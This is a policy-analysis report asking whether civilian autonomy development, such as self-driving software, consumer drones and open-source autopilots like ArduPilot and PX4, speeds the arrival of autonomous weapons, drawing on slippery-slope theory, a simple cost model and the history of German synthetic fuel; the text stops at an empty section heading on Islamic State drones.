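# Does civilian autonomy development create momentum toward weapon autonomy?

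## The claim and its terms

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have operated a few of them for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and governments have discussed a treaty on them at the United Nations since 2014. In this report, civilian autonomy means machines that perceive, decide and act with little human input for ordinary purposes such as driving, delivery and inspection. Companies and universities have built many of these machines over the same years.

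Civilian autonomous machines and autonomous weapons can use much of the same technology. Software that follows a cyclist across a video image can follow a soldier, and a small drone that carries a parcel can carry a grenade. Some writers therefore predict that progress in civilian autonomy will make autonomous weapons more likely, even if nobody doing the civilian work wants them. This prediction has the form of a slippery-slope argument, which claims that a step acceptable in itself makes a worse step more likely. Civilian work might do this by making the weapon cheaper, by getting people used to machines that make dangerous decisions, by creating firms with something to sell, or by dividing the change into steps too small to provoke objection. These are separate causal claims, but testing any of them means asking whether weapon autonomy would have come as soon, or at all, without the civilian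 work.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most widely used definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The distinction therefore depends on who selects the target, as Noah Tan explains in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition, calling a weapon autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Governments have still not agreed on a common definition for international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

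Many weapons that newspapers call autonomous are not autonomous in this sense, because a person chooses the target. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone or missile over the last stretch to its target. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself on impact, could chase a target after losing the radio link, but a person had flown the drone and chosen the target first. Some cases are less clear. The Pentagon lets an operator select a "particular formation of enemy tanks" as one target group, and Tan asks what happens if the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

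Some quite old weapons, however, do meet the definition. In 2013 the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the American Patriot and Phalanx anti-missile systems and Israel's Iron Dome, which operators switch on and can override. Tan adds the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, before consumer drones and modern image recognition. So the literal answer to whether autonomous weapons would exist "at all" without today's civilian work is yes, because some already did. But civilian work could plausibly have hastened cheaper and more general weapons that pick out vehicles or people through a camera.

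The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous, so it does not cover a drone that flies itself over a battlefield and sends back pictures. Its strictest requirement, approval by three senior officials before formal development and by three before fielding, applies only to weapons meant to choose their own targets, and some defensive uses are exempt. The military can therefore borrow repeatedly from civilian technology before anyone in the Pentagon has to ask whether the result is an autonomous weapon.

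The January 2023 text is the latest confirmed version of the directive, but it may have changed in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon met it. In the same memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI. This is an order for transfer, meaning the movement of a component, program, dataset, skill or company from civilian to military use. A government seeking out civilian technology is a different cause from civilian technology spreading into weapons without such an effort, although the resulting weapons may look the same.

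### Six functions, unevenly supplied

Engineers automate machines one function at a time, so "autonomy" is not a single property that a machine has or lacks. Civilian industry has had reason to work on only some of these functions.

| Function | What the machine does | Nearest civilian counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Stays stable and under control in the air | Camera and delivery drones |
| Navigating | Finds its way to a place | Drones that follow maps and satellite positioning; self-driving cars |
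| Tracking | Follows a moving object and estimates where it will go | Self-driving cars watching pedestrians and traffic |
| Recognising | Assigns an object to a category, such as truck or person | Image-recognition software |
| Selecting | Settles on this object as the one to attack | None direct; game-playing programs make loosely similar choices |
| Engaging | Uses force against the target | None; the munition comes from the arms industry |

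People disagree about how far the civilian entries in this table take a weapon-builder. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes briefing diplomats in Geneva in 2015. Russell argues that all the component technologies existed by then: quadcopters of every size, self-driving car software that tracked people and vehicles, and explosives already used on remotely piloted drones. His robotics colleagues thought combining them would take "18 months, tops", while campaigners for a ban were estimating 20 to 30 years.

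*Disruption Anticipated* (2018), a chapter from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes some autonomous tasks as much harder than others. Drone navigation is fairly easy, because the sky holds few obstacles and the machine needs little more than a map, coordinates and a list of forbidden zones. Driving is harder, because a car must predict where every nearby driver, cyclist and pedestrian will be in a few seconds. Identifying one specific truck carrying specific people, with enough certainty to fire, is harder again by "multiple orders of magnitude" than telling a car from a bicycle at close range. The chapter's image-recognition figures are long out of date, but its main point still holds, because being able to navigate to a village does not enable a machine to identify whom to attack there.

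Much of this disagreement comes from the standard each side has in mind. Chatham House's standard is a weapon that kills the right person and no bystanders. Russell notes that a self-driving car must not make mistakes, whereas a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, because a commander can send three. Anderson and Waxman point out that a weapon that fires at whatever is shooting, without taking account of civilians, is much easier to build than a lawful one. So how much of the work civilian technology supplies depends on how careful the buyer is, and ordinary recognition software wired to a trigger may be enough for a careless one.

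In the war in Ukraine, the functions are arriving separately. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine there, but that most drones still need a link to a human operator to fly, identify targets and fire. Accounts conflict on whether any drone now does all of this itself. The paper states both that nobody has fielded such a drone, with Russia's V2U coming closest, and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. In Just Security, Tan cites Ukrainian intelligence that the V2U was deployed in February 2025, and reports that it can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator.

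### One premise, opposite conclusions

The best-known statement of the link is by Anderson and Waxman. In 2013 they called the increasing automation of weapons "frankly inevitable", partly because technology in general is becoming more automated, from self-driving cars to high-frequency trading. In *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars* (2015), they argued that to the extent that people come to see automated systems as safer and more reliable than human judgment in civilian life, the use of those systems "will almost certainly migrate" into military life. Generations who trust self-driving cars, they wrote, are likely to "demand, as a moral matter," that armies use the same kind of technology to reduce the harms of war.

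This claim is conditional on trust, and Anderson and Waxman add that it depends largely on whether the systems work. It is also not a slippery-slope argument, which needs a bad outcome, because they think the migration could spare civilians. Whether their causal account is right is therefore a separate question from whether the result would be bad. Their account also includes causes unrelated to cars: missiles arrive too fast for human reactions, enemies jam radio links, and politicians want to protect their troops. In the 2013 essay they expected genuine weapon autonomy to stay rare and to arise from special factors such as reaction speed. If those factors are enough, the self-driving car is a parallel development and not a cause. Their best reply is that private industry is developing the enabling technologies "independent of military demand and investment". That makes the technologies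 available, but it does not show that armies would have gone without them otherwise.

The Chatham House chapter focuses on hardware and skills rather than trust. It points to an "increasing inability to disambiguate" commercial drone autonomy from the military kind, and concludes that a ban on a military technology "may not be practical" when equal or better versions may be on sale to civilians. It warns that as expertise moves to commercial firms, governments may become unable to judge what they buy and may field unsafe systems. Yet the chapter also includes some of the better evidence that working technology does not easily create momentum toward weapons. The US Navy developed the X-47 as an autonomous fighter-bomber and ran many successful trials at sea, but then planned to use it as a refuelling tanker. The chapter reports that the American services had favoured piloted aircraft and quarrelled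 over uncrewed ones, and the successful trials did not push them into using the X-47 as a bomber.

The same premise has led others to the opposite policy. In July 2015, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Russell, who helped launch the letter, explains the underlying fear in the Issues in Science and Technology essay. A lethal machine can be smaller without a human operator. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, a shipping container could hold a million of them, and nobody would need to supervise each one. Mass production would make them cheap, and Russell classes the result as a weapon of mass destruction.

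Both camps agree that the parts needed for autonomous weapons are readily available. Opponents of a ban infer that no treaty could keep those parts out of weapons, and Anderson and Waxman expect that someone will sell an unlawful version whatever the United States does. They prefer legal standards that develop alongside the technology. Supporters infer that governments must prohibit the weapons before production begins, since nobody can withdraw the parts. The camps disagree about whether a ban can hold while the parts stay legal. Russell thinks it can, and notes that many countries let police use irritant chemicals that the chemical-weapons ban forbids in war. The camps also differ over civilian deaths. Anderson and Waxman hope for greater precision, while Russell replies that precision is the wrong measure if far more people use the weapons, in far more places. Evidence that civilian autonomy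 development creates momentum toward weapon autonomy would not settle either dispute.

### From civilian machine to weapon, or from supervised weapon to unsupervised

Arguments about momentum often conflate two processes. In one, a civilian machine, or a habit of trusting civilian machines, leads to a weapon. In the other, people loosen their control over weapons they already have. Anderson and Waxman's phrase "one small automated step at a time" mostly describes the second. In their example, a small armed robot scouts ahead of an infantry team and flags a threat, and a soldier decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot attacks unless the soldier vetoes it. After that, it fires on its own and asks permission only when it expects harm to civilians above a set level. Then an enemy learns to jam the link between robot and soldier, and the designers have a reason to remove it. Armies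 could take all of these steps without any civilian machine to prompt them.

There is plenty of evidence that control can loosen in this way. The drone maker Anduril markets its Altius as supervised by an operator who can intervene, and the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person makes the final decision to strike. Tan thinks the drone could be an autonomous weapon and that its makers and users choose to run it as a semi-autonomous one. A change of procedure might be enough to make it autonomous. The directive would not prevent this, since it forbids no type of autonomous weapon, as a writer for War on the Rocks points out. It mainly requires that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) charges that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped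 that requirement. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, a defence official says that a human has always been in the loop under the directive, but its text does not require this.

None of this shows whether self-driving cars or camera drones bring autonomous weapons closer. The two slides do occur together in one common case: soldiers arm a shop-bought drone, fly it by hand, add terminal guidance once the enemy starts jamming, and finally let it choose targets. Civilian industry supplied the drone, but jamming created the pressure for autonomy, so blaming the last step on the drone's civilian origin needs a further argument.

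### What would count as evidence

A civilian part in a weapon is weak evidence for the claim, since an army that buys a motor from a hobby shop might otherwise have ordered one from a defence contractor. Supporting the claim requires linking a particular component, dataset or program to the functions that matter, especially target recognition and selection, and giving some reason to think that a military substitute would have come later or cost too much. The claim also gains support if armies at peace take up weapon autonomy soon after civilian breakthroughs. If only armies that are fighting, or expect to fight, take it up, war is the likelier explanation, and may also be why civilian parts end up in weapons. Researchers can test Anderson and Waxman's version by surveying whether people who trust self-driving vehicles are more willing to accept autonomous weapons, after controlling for general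 enthusiasm about technology. Their prediction concerned future generations, so polls in the 2020s can test only its early stages.

Several findings would count against the claim. One is a weapon that armed forces made autonomous through their own research, as the Harpy may have been. Another is a civilian technology that matured and spread while the matching weapon never gained acceptance. A third is evidence that civilian technology helped weapons fly and navigate but armies had to develop target selection themselves. Whether a weapon would have arrived "as soon" without civilian work and whether it would have arrived "at all" may also have different answers. Civilian work could have brought camera-guided autonomous weapons forward by several years even if armies would eventually have paid for them anyway, and those years could matter a good deal to people negotiating a treaty.

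## How one step can make the next more likely

The slippery-slope argument about civilian autonomy rests on a claim of cause and effect. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision A, which someone finds appealing, ends up "materially increasing the probability" that other people will bring about a decision B, which that person opposes. Under this definition, the claim can be tested by comparing the probability of B with and without A.

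The definition does not require B to be likely. If civilian drones raised the chance of some weapon from 5% to 15%, the argument would hold even though the weapon would probably never appear. The economist Mario Rizzo and his co-author Glen Whitman likewise say in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that one step makes the next more likely, not inevitable. The definition also requires a comparison with a world in which A never happened, which is harder than comparing the years before A with the years after. If an autonomous weapon had a 90% chance of arriving without civilian work, that work could add at most ten percentage points to the chance that it arrives at all.

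### Logical slopes and causal slopes

In *Where do slippery slopes live*, Stancu (2026) reports that philosophers still have no agreed definition of slippery slope arguments. In 1992 Douglas Walton distinguished slopes that depend on vague concepts, on precedent, on a causal chain, or on all three combined. A simpler division, common in the later literature, separates logical slopes from causal ones.

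A logical slope is the claim that no principled line separates A from B, so anyone who accepts A has no good reason to refuse B. For autonomy, the claim might be that a society that lets software decide when a car should swerve has already given software life-and-death decisions, so it cannot consistently object to software that decides whom to shoot. This version fails because there is a clear line between software that tries to avoid hitting people and software that selects people to hit. The argument is stronger within the military, where the steps are closer together. If an operator may designate a formation of enemy tanks as one target, it is hard to say why the operator may not designate a larger formation, or every tank in a valley.

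A causal slope can exist even where the line is clear. Volokh argues that what matters is whether other citizens, judges and legislators will choose to draw it there. He quotes an objection by the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg that a democratic society that can stop now will also be able to stop later, so it need not stop yet. Volokh replies that the people who accept A and reject B are often not the people who later decide on B, and may lose control of that decision by helping A along.

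*Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, a review by van der Burg (1993), reports Walton's view that a slippery slope argument can reasonably shift the burden of proof to the other side. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, an encyclopedia article by van der Burg (2012), adds that these arguments are not fallacies but seldom fully convince, and that they matter most in institutions such as law. The Pentagon's weapons reviews are an institution where one approval can serve as a model for the next, but no such institution connects a parcel drone to a weapon. This is a problem for the claim that civilian autonomy development creates momentum toward weapon autonomy, which has to rest on a causal link instead.

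### Volokh's mechanisms

Volokh divides the slippery slope into separate routes by which one step, A, can lead to another, B. His running example is the fear that gun registration will lead to gun confiscation. He finds six ways it might, but thinks only two are fairly plausible, and neither requires anyone to change their mind about guns. With registration, the police would know which houses to search, and they might also have legal grounds for searching them.

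He developed the list for legislatures, voters and courts, and says he did not look closely at executive decisions. This matters here because governments usually decide on weapon autonomy through procurement, and because thousands of companies and laboratories produce civilian autonomy without anyone voting on it as a whole. A voter who fears gun confiscation can oppose registration, but nobody can refuse civilian autonomy in the same way. The routes on his list still apply, some better than others.

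**Cost-lowering.** Volokh imagines a town considering police cameras on its street lamps. Twenty per cent of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want the full system. But 30% of each of the last two groups think any cameras cost too much, so a proposal for the full system would win only 42%. A proposal for plain cameras wins 56%, and the town installs them. A few years later, adding face recognition is proposed at no extra cost, and the 60% who wanted the full system all vote for it. The voters who wanted only plain cameras helped bring about the result they like least, though nobody's opinion of surveillance changed.

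Besides equipment such as the cameras, Volokh lists information, experience and legal powers among the things a first step can pay for. Civilian autonomy supplies tools (motors, sensors, processors) and information in the form of labelled images and maps. It also supplies experience, since the first users of a technology make the expensive mistakes. Legal powers probably matter little, because armies have their own test ranges and do not need a city's permission to try out a vehicle. If this mechanism is at work, buyers who wanted autonomy but could not justify the price should adopt it as civilian prices fall, while buyers who object in principle should go on refusing. Adoption should also be faster for functions that civilian industry supplies, such as stable flight, than for those it does not.

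Volokh, in *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes as Multi-Peaked Preferences Slippery Slopes*, treats this as a special case of a wider pattern in which some people like the halfway position least. In the camera example, these are the voters who would rather have no cameras but think that, once the town has bought them, it might as well get full use out of them. A defence ministry could easily think the same way. It might never have paid for autonomous drones from scratch, but if it owns ten thousand remotely piloted ones and the enemy has learned to jam them, it may prefer upgrading them to autonomy over leaving them useless.

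**Equality.** Other people dislike the halfway position because they think it unfair. In Volokh's example, a change needs 55% of the vote. Only half the voters would support school vouchers that parents can use at any private school, religious or not, but 60% support vouchers for secular schools alone. Once those pass, a fifth of the electorate, who wanted no vouchers but think it worse to exclude religious schools, support extending them, and vouchers for all schools also win 60%.

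In the case of autonomy, the equivalent voter would prefer no machine decisions anywhere but would think it wrong to allow them on the roads and forbid them in war. Anderson and Waxman's prediction about generations who trust self-driving cars is somewhat similar. But probably few people see an inconsistency, since cars and weapons differ so obviously. The mechanism is more plausible between one weapon and another. If a government lets machines shoot down missiles without human approval, officers will ask why machines may not also fire at launchers.

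**Attitude-altering.** Volokh's example is the pen register, a device that records which telephone numbers a person dials. The US Supreme Court allowed police to use pen registers without a warrant in 1979. When Congress debated similar tracking of email and web use in 2001, both sides argued over how closely it resembled pen registers. Hardly anyone asked whether police should have been allowed to use pen registers that way, because people assumed the practice was proper if it was legal.

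Volokh's explanation is that most people lack the time to work out a view on police searches, so they treat the law as evidence of what experts concluded. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, he conjectures that this will happen most where people have no strong feelings already, are pragmatists without a fixed ideology, trust the legal system, and think the subject needs expertise. Autonomy does seem to need expertise, but many people already have firm views about killing. The effect should therefore be stronger on technical beliefs, such as whether machines see reliably, than on moral ones. A regulator who licenses driverless taxis may persuade the public that the software works without persuading them that it should choose whom to kill. If the taxis crash, the effect can reverse and make the public trust the software less.

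**Small-change.** Suppose a legislator proposes banning .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and the ban would make little difference to crime or gun rights, so most people won't care. Volokh adds that journalists will lose interest by the sixth or seventh such law, and that anyone who fights hard over a rare rifle looks like a crank. A series of bans can therefore pass even though the public would have rejected them if they had been proposed together.

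Small changes do not all lead in the same direction, however. Volokh expects apathy to favour whichever side has the support of elite institutions or the more committed followers. In the public debate over autonomous weapons, the committed followers are mostly campaigners for a ban, who might be able to stop small steps that voters ignore. They have less chance of stopping a software update inside an existing drone programme, because outsiders may never hear about it. This mechanism therefore gives reason to expect a drift toward weapon autonomy inside armed forces, but does little to show whether parcel drones start it.

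**Political power.** If a country legalises marijuana but forbids advertising it, a large industry comes into the open and can use its money, employees and friendly legislators to fight the advertising ban. Volokh also gives an example that doesn't involve money. In it, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half support it by 75% to 25%, so the ban loses with 47.5% of the vote. If training requirements then discourage new owners until only 40% of voters have guns, the ban wins with 53%, even though no individual voter has changed their view.

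Civilian autonomy creates an industry in the same way, and a company with engineers, factories and disappointed investors may look for a military customer. If this mechanism operates, we would expect firms that began in civilian markets to lobby and seek military sales, especially when those markets shrink. But the people in this new constituency won't necessarily support autonomous weapons, and some may oppose them, as thousands of AI researchers did when they signed the 2015 letter calling for a ban.

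**Political momentum.** After the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, the congressman Charles Schumer said that the gun lobby had lost its "aura of invincibility". Legislators do not know how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they judge a movement's strength partly by its last result, and a movement that has just won finds the next vote easier. This mechanism requires the same movement to be behind both A and B. The companies that campaign for driverless-taxi licences are not, in general, campaigning for autonomous weapons, so a defence committee learns little from their victories about the strength of support for such weapons. Political momentum, if it matters here at all, is more likely to matter in arms-control talks, where repeated failure makes the campaigners look weak.

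A can also make B less likely. In *Slippery Slope June*, a later serialisation of the article, Volokh suggests that gun registration could energise gun owners, or work so badly that its supporters lose faith in gun control generally. He also warns that refusing A might cause a backlash that produces B. By the same reasoning, a country that suppressed civilian robotics could leave the field to military laboratories that face less outside scrutiny. P(B given A) reflects the net effect of all these mechanisms, so finding one that leads from A to B does not establish a slope.

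### An illustration: when the civilian share decides

A small piece of arithmetic shows when the cost-lowering mechanism matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a state builds an autonomous weapon if

V > (1 − t)S + M + N

V is the weapon's military value to the state. S is the full cost of the technology that the weapon shares with civilian machines, and t is the share of S that civilian work has already paid, from 0 to 1. M is the cost of adapting that technology for military use, and N is the political, legal and moral drawbacks of having such a weapon. V, S, M and N are in the same arbitrary units. S is 70 and M is 10 throughout the table.

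| Case | V | N | Total cost if t = 0 | Total cost if t = 1 | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate value, low political price | 60 | 10 | 90 | 20 | Builds only if t is above about 0.43 |
| High value, low political price | 120 | 10 | 90 | 20 | Builds whatever civilians do |
| Moderate value, high political price | 60 | 60 | 140 | 70 | Never builds |

With V at 60, and M and N adding up to 20, the state can spend at most 40 on shared technology. It builds once its part of the 70 drops below 40, which happens when t passes 3/7, or about 0.43.

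Civilian development changes the outcome only in the first case. In general, it can do so only when V is greater than M + N, so that the weapon is worth having if the shared technology is free, but no greater than S + M + N, so that the state would not pay for everything itself. With these figures, V must be above 20 and no higher than 90. The width of this range equals S, so it is wider for weapons that depend more on shared technology and narrow for a weapon that is nearly all explosive and radar.

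The rule also covers the other mechanisms. Attitude-altering and equality slopes lower N. Political momentum lowers officials' estimate of N, whether or not N itself falls. Political power can lower N, and it can also raise officials' estimate of V, because they count jobs and contracts in their districts as part of the weapon's value. The small-change mechanism changes none of the terms but splits the decision into steps. In the third case, where civilian work pays for everything, the state faces a total cost of 70 and refuses. If officials introduce the same weapon in four steps, each useful by itself and each provoking opposition worth only 5, the total cost is 30 and they go ahead.

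Mechanisms that are each too weak alone can also be enough together. In the first case with t at 0.3, the cost is 69 and the state refuses. With no civilian contribution but with N reduced from 10 to 0, the cost is 80 and the state again refuses. With both changes, the cost is 59 and the state builds. A researcher who tested each mechanism separately could therefore miss their combined effect.

The rule leaves out several things, some of which would make civilian work look more important. One is rival states. If cheap civilian parts lead a neighbour to build the weapon, the value of having one too might rise from 60 to 100, and the state would build it even if it had to pay the full 90. Civilian work would have caused that weapon by raising V, even though the state took nothing from civilian industry. The rule also leaves out armed groups that are not states. A militia may value a weapon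 very highly and face almost no political penalty for it, yet be unable to raise 70 for the shared technology. For such buyers, the civilian contribution probably decides whether they get the weapon at all, and consumer drones are the obvious case to examine.

The model also leaves out time. Suppose that V starts at 60 and grows by 5 a year as threats increase. If civilian work has paid half the shared cost, the total is 55 and the state builds at once. If it has paid nothing, the state builds a little over six years later, when V passes 90. Civilian work then has no effect on whether the state builds, but it makes the state build about six years sooner. Governments also rarely make a single decision to build. They fund a study, then a prototype, then a trial, and what they have already spent affects what they do next.

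### Common causes

The probability test can mislead, because A can go together with B without causing it when a third factor produces both. Suppose that fifty of a hundred countries are under military threat. Forty of the threatened countries have a strong civilian drone industry, because their governments encourage one, but only ten of the fifty safe countries do. Suppose also that 90% of threatened countries and 10% of safe ones build autonomous weapons, whether or not they have a drone industry.

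Of the fifty countries with a drone industry, 37 (74%) build the weapons, compared with 13 (26%) of the fifty without one. A researcher comparing these figures would conclude that the industry nearly triples the risk, although the example is constructed so that it has no effect. The researcher would find the mistake only by comparing countries under the same degree of threat. In the real case, war is the most likely common cause. Cheaper computing is another, since better processors would have improved both cars and missiles even if the two industries had never exchanged parts.

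Volokh acknowledges this weakness in his own evidence. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he says we can't be sure that registration helped cause it. Growing public opposition to guns could have led to both laws. He also calls for historical case studies, including studies of cases where a slippery slope seemed likely but didn't occur.

People can just as easily make the opposite error. Volokh observes that once B has happened, people tend to assume that powerful social forces made it certain, and so overlook an earlier decision that changed its course. An army at war can always say that it needed the weapon, and in hindsight that need will seem sufficient. So it is not enough to show that military demand was strong. One must also show that the military would have paid for all of S by about the same date.

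### Technological momentum and synthetic petrol

The word "momentum" in debates about technology comes largely from the American historian Thomas Hughes. He used it to mean the tendency of a large technical system to keep growing because of the people, money and skills committed to it, which is different from what Volokh means by political momentum. *Momentum*, an explanatory essay from Simon Fraser University, gives the example of electricity supply. The industry keeps building around huge central generators because changing direction costs so much, so its path comes to look inevitable.

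Hughes made the argument in *Technological Momentum in History*, a 1969 paper about German chemistry that the Swedish historian Bosse Sundin summarises in *Syntetisk bensin*. At Nuremberg after the Second World War, prosecutors accused directors of the chemical company I.G. Farben of conspiring with the Nazis to rearm Germany. Hughes thought this was partly wrong, and argued that the company's own technical system had carried its engineers towards the regime.

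The system grew out of the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia by combining hydrogen with nitrogen from the air under high pressure and heat. After the First World War, German industry used the process for peaceful purposes, mainly to make fertiliser. But the industry had trained chemists and engineers in high-pressure work, and making fertiliser did not keep them busy. They had laboratories, reactors and skills that few others possessed, and they looked for other uses for them. During the 1920s they extended the technique to methanol and then to petrol made from coal.

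Friedrich Bergius, a chemist who had worked for a time with Fritz Haber, patented the process for making petrol from coal in 1913 and had a plant running continuously by 1921. His petrol was too poor in quality to compete with petrol from crude oil, and he had paid too little attention to catalysts. In 1925 he handed development over to the group that became I.G. Farben, where Carl Bosch had the catalysts and the high-pressure experience. In 1927 the company built a large plant at Leuna, in eastern Germany, where it already made ammonia. The plant could soon produce 300,000 cubic metres of petrol a year, roughly as much as Sweden imported.

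Then oil prices fell and the Depression arrived. The project had nearly failed because of its enormous costs, according to HKW's *The Magnifying Glass*, and in the early 1930s the Nazi party was attacking I.G. Farben and denouncing Bosch as a liberal. The company nevertheless signed the "Gasoline Agreement" with the new government in 1933, hoping for guaranteed sales. Hughes argues that the company signed because its engineers needed a customer for a technology they could not bear to abandon, and the regime offered to be one. Germany added eleven more plants during the 1930s. Output peaked in 1944 at more than three million cubic metres, most of it high-octane aviation fuel. According to the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry*, these plants "kept Germany fighting".

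The engineers need not have wanted a war for this to happen. The historian Peter Hayes, in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, finds that Bosch opposed the Nazis but laid the basis on which they later recruited his colleague Krauch and the rest of the industry. The political-power mechanism took an unusual form here, because the company mainly found that a state with very large ambitions was the only buyer left for synthetic fuel, rather than lobbying a reluctant state into wanting it. In the terms of the illustration, earlier work had already covered much of S, and V was high under the new government.

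The ammonia process was not purely civilian to begin with, though, which weakens the case as evidence that civilian technology leads to military use. Chemists developed it just before and during the First World War. In 1916 the Nobel committee for chemistry hesitated over a prize for Bosch, partly because the invention was then a weapon in the struggle between the great powers. The sequence runs from war to peace and back to war, and some of the skills that I.G. Farben wanted to use in the 1920s came from the first war.

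The rival explanation is that Germany needed liquid fuel, because it had a great deal of coal but little oil. Krammer (1978), in *Fueling the Third Reich*, describes turning coal into oil as the main aim of German scientists at the end of the First World War, fifteen years before the Nazis took power. Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, adds that liquid fuels were also attractive in peacetime because they burned without smoke, held more energy and were easier to handle. After 1945 the Allies took the strongest version of this demand-led view. They held that the Nazi government had created the industry for strategic reasons, as *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis* recounts.

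That cannot be quite right, since the Leuna plant was running before 1933. Momentum also doesn't explain why one plant became twelve. The most reasonable reading is that the company's existing skills and investment explain why Germany had a working process ready when Hitler came to power, and that the regime's plans explain the expansion. Hayes regards Hughes's paper as path-breaking but says that his own later book on I.G. Farben supersedes it. He cites evidence that the company had not recovered its costs by 1945, which fits a firm protecting an old investment better than one that had spotted an easy profit.

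Sundin accepts Hughes's thesis for Germany but warns that it can leave a false impression, because nearly every industrial country was interested in synthetic petrol. Britain, Italy, Japan, Hungary, South Africa and Australia all took up or studied the German method. Sweden, which had forests and almost no coal, hoped to make oil from wood, and had an experimental plant ready in 1932 at an ammunition factory in Stockholm. Swedish engineers were trying to solve a national fuel problem, without a large high-pressure industry pushing them, and their trial-and-error work failed. When war cut off oil imports, Sweden had to rely on other fuels.

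A rough comparison with Germany suggests that demand alone was not enough to produce the technology on time. Both countries wanted domestic fuel, partly for defence, but only Germany had years of experience and capital in high-pressure chemistry. Germany also had coal, a far larger economy and, after 1933, a government preparing for a major war, and one comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors from those of its experience and capital.

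Hughes never claimed that momentum is irresistible. In American Heritage's *We Get Technology We Deserve*, he rejects the idea that technology drags society behind it, and points out that nervous town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years. *Technological inevitability* (2008), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, goes further. It argues that the railway did not make Chicago's grain elevators and futures market inevitable, because other arrangements would have solved the same business problems about as well.

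In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that missiles became more accurate because particular laboratories, companies and officers worked to make accuracy a goal, against others in the armed services who cared less about it. He rejected the idea that the technology had a natural tendency to become more accurate. Airliners used related instruments, which work out position by measuring acceleration. Once these were accurate enough for the airlines, their makers competed on reliability. Customers with different needs took a shared technology in different directions, which is a reason to doubt that progress in civilian autonomy would, on its own, lead to progress on choosing targets.

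## Consumer drones as weapons

Small drones are the best test of whether civilian development makes autonomous weapons cheaper, because soldiers have bought them in ordinary shops and taken their software from hobbyists. Civilian industry certainly paid much of the cost of the drones. But people still fly most of them by hand, so cheap drones are evidence of momentum toward weapon autonomy only if they also made target-selection software cheaper or made armies want it more.

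### Camera drones and free autopilots

A four-rotor drone needs a computer to keep it level by adjusting the speed of each motor many times a second. DJI, a Chinese company that became the world's largest maker of consumer drones, sold drones with this control built in. It released its first Phantom camera drone in 2013. By July 2016, according to the military affairs site Small Wars Journal, every Apple Store, Target and Best Buy in the United States stocked the Phantom 4, and each new model had cost about the same, roughly $1,200.

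Hobbyists were meanwhile writing autopilots and giving them away. One of these, ArduPilot, is open-source software, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that co-creator Chris Anderson said in 2025 that he had launched it from his basement 18 years earlier. *An Overview of the Drone Open-Source Ecosystem* (2021) reports that ArduPilot is on more than a million vehicles and lists "fully autonomous" flight among its features. Here the phrase means only that the drone takes off, follows a route and stays inside a virtual fence after a person has chosen its purpose and marked points on a map.

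ArduPilot's main rival, PX4, began at the Swiss university ETH Zurich in 2008. Lorenz Meier, a master's student, wanted drones to fly themselves using computer vision, and recruited 14 other students. The team won a European contest for indoor autonomy in 2009 and released its software as open source, according to Auterion, the company Meier later co-founded. In 2011 the students scrapped their work and started over, and the first stable version came out in 2013. Modules that run PX4 or its predecessor can cost as little as €100, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones*.

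Some of the people who built these autopilots tried to keep them out of weapons. In ArduPilot's developer code of conduct (2018), team members pledge not to knowingly support weaponising systems that use the software. In the project's forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a worried user asked why related products kept turning up in Middle Eastern military drones. A reply called it regrettable and said the team had voted to stay out of such work. But the code of conduct binds only the project's community, and the software's licence lets anyone run it for any purpose. ETH Zurich told Swiss television that it regretted the use of PX4 in war but had no legal recourse.

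Armies also sought out the software. The US Department of Defense made PX4 the standard for the army's small reconnaissance drones, according to the investment agency Greater Zurich Area. At the time, Auterion's ethics code still excluded weapons, but the company now offers technology for "kinetic military use". When PX4 became the standard, civilian developers had largely solved flying and navigating, the first two of the six functions a weapon-builder needs.

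### Islamic State, 2016–17

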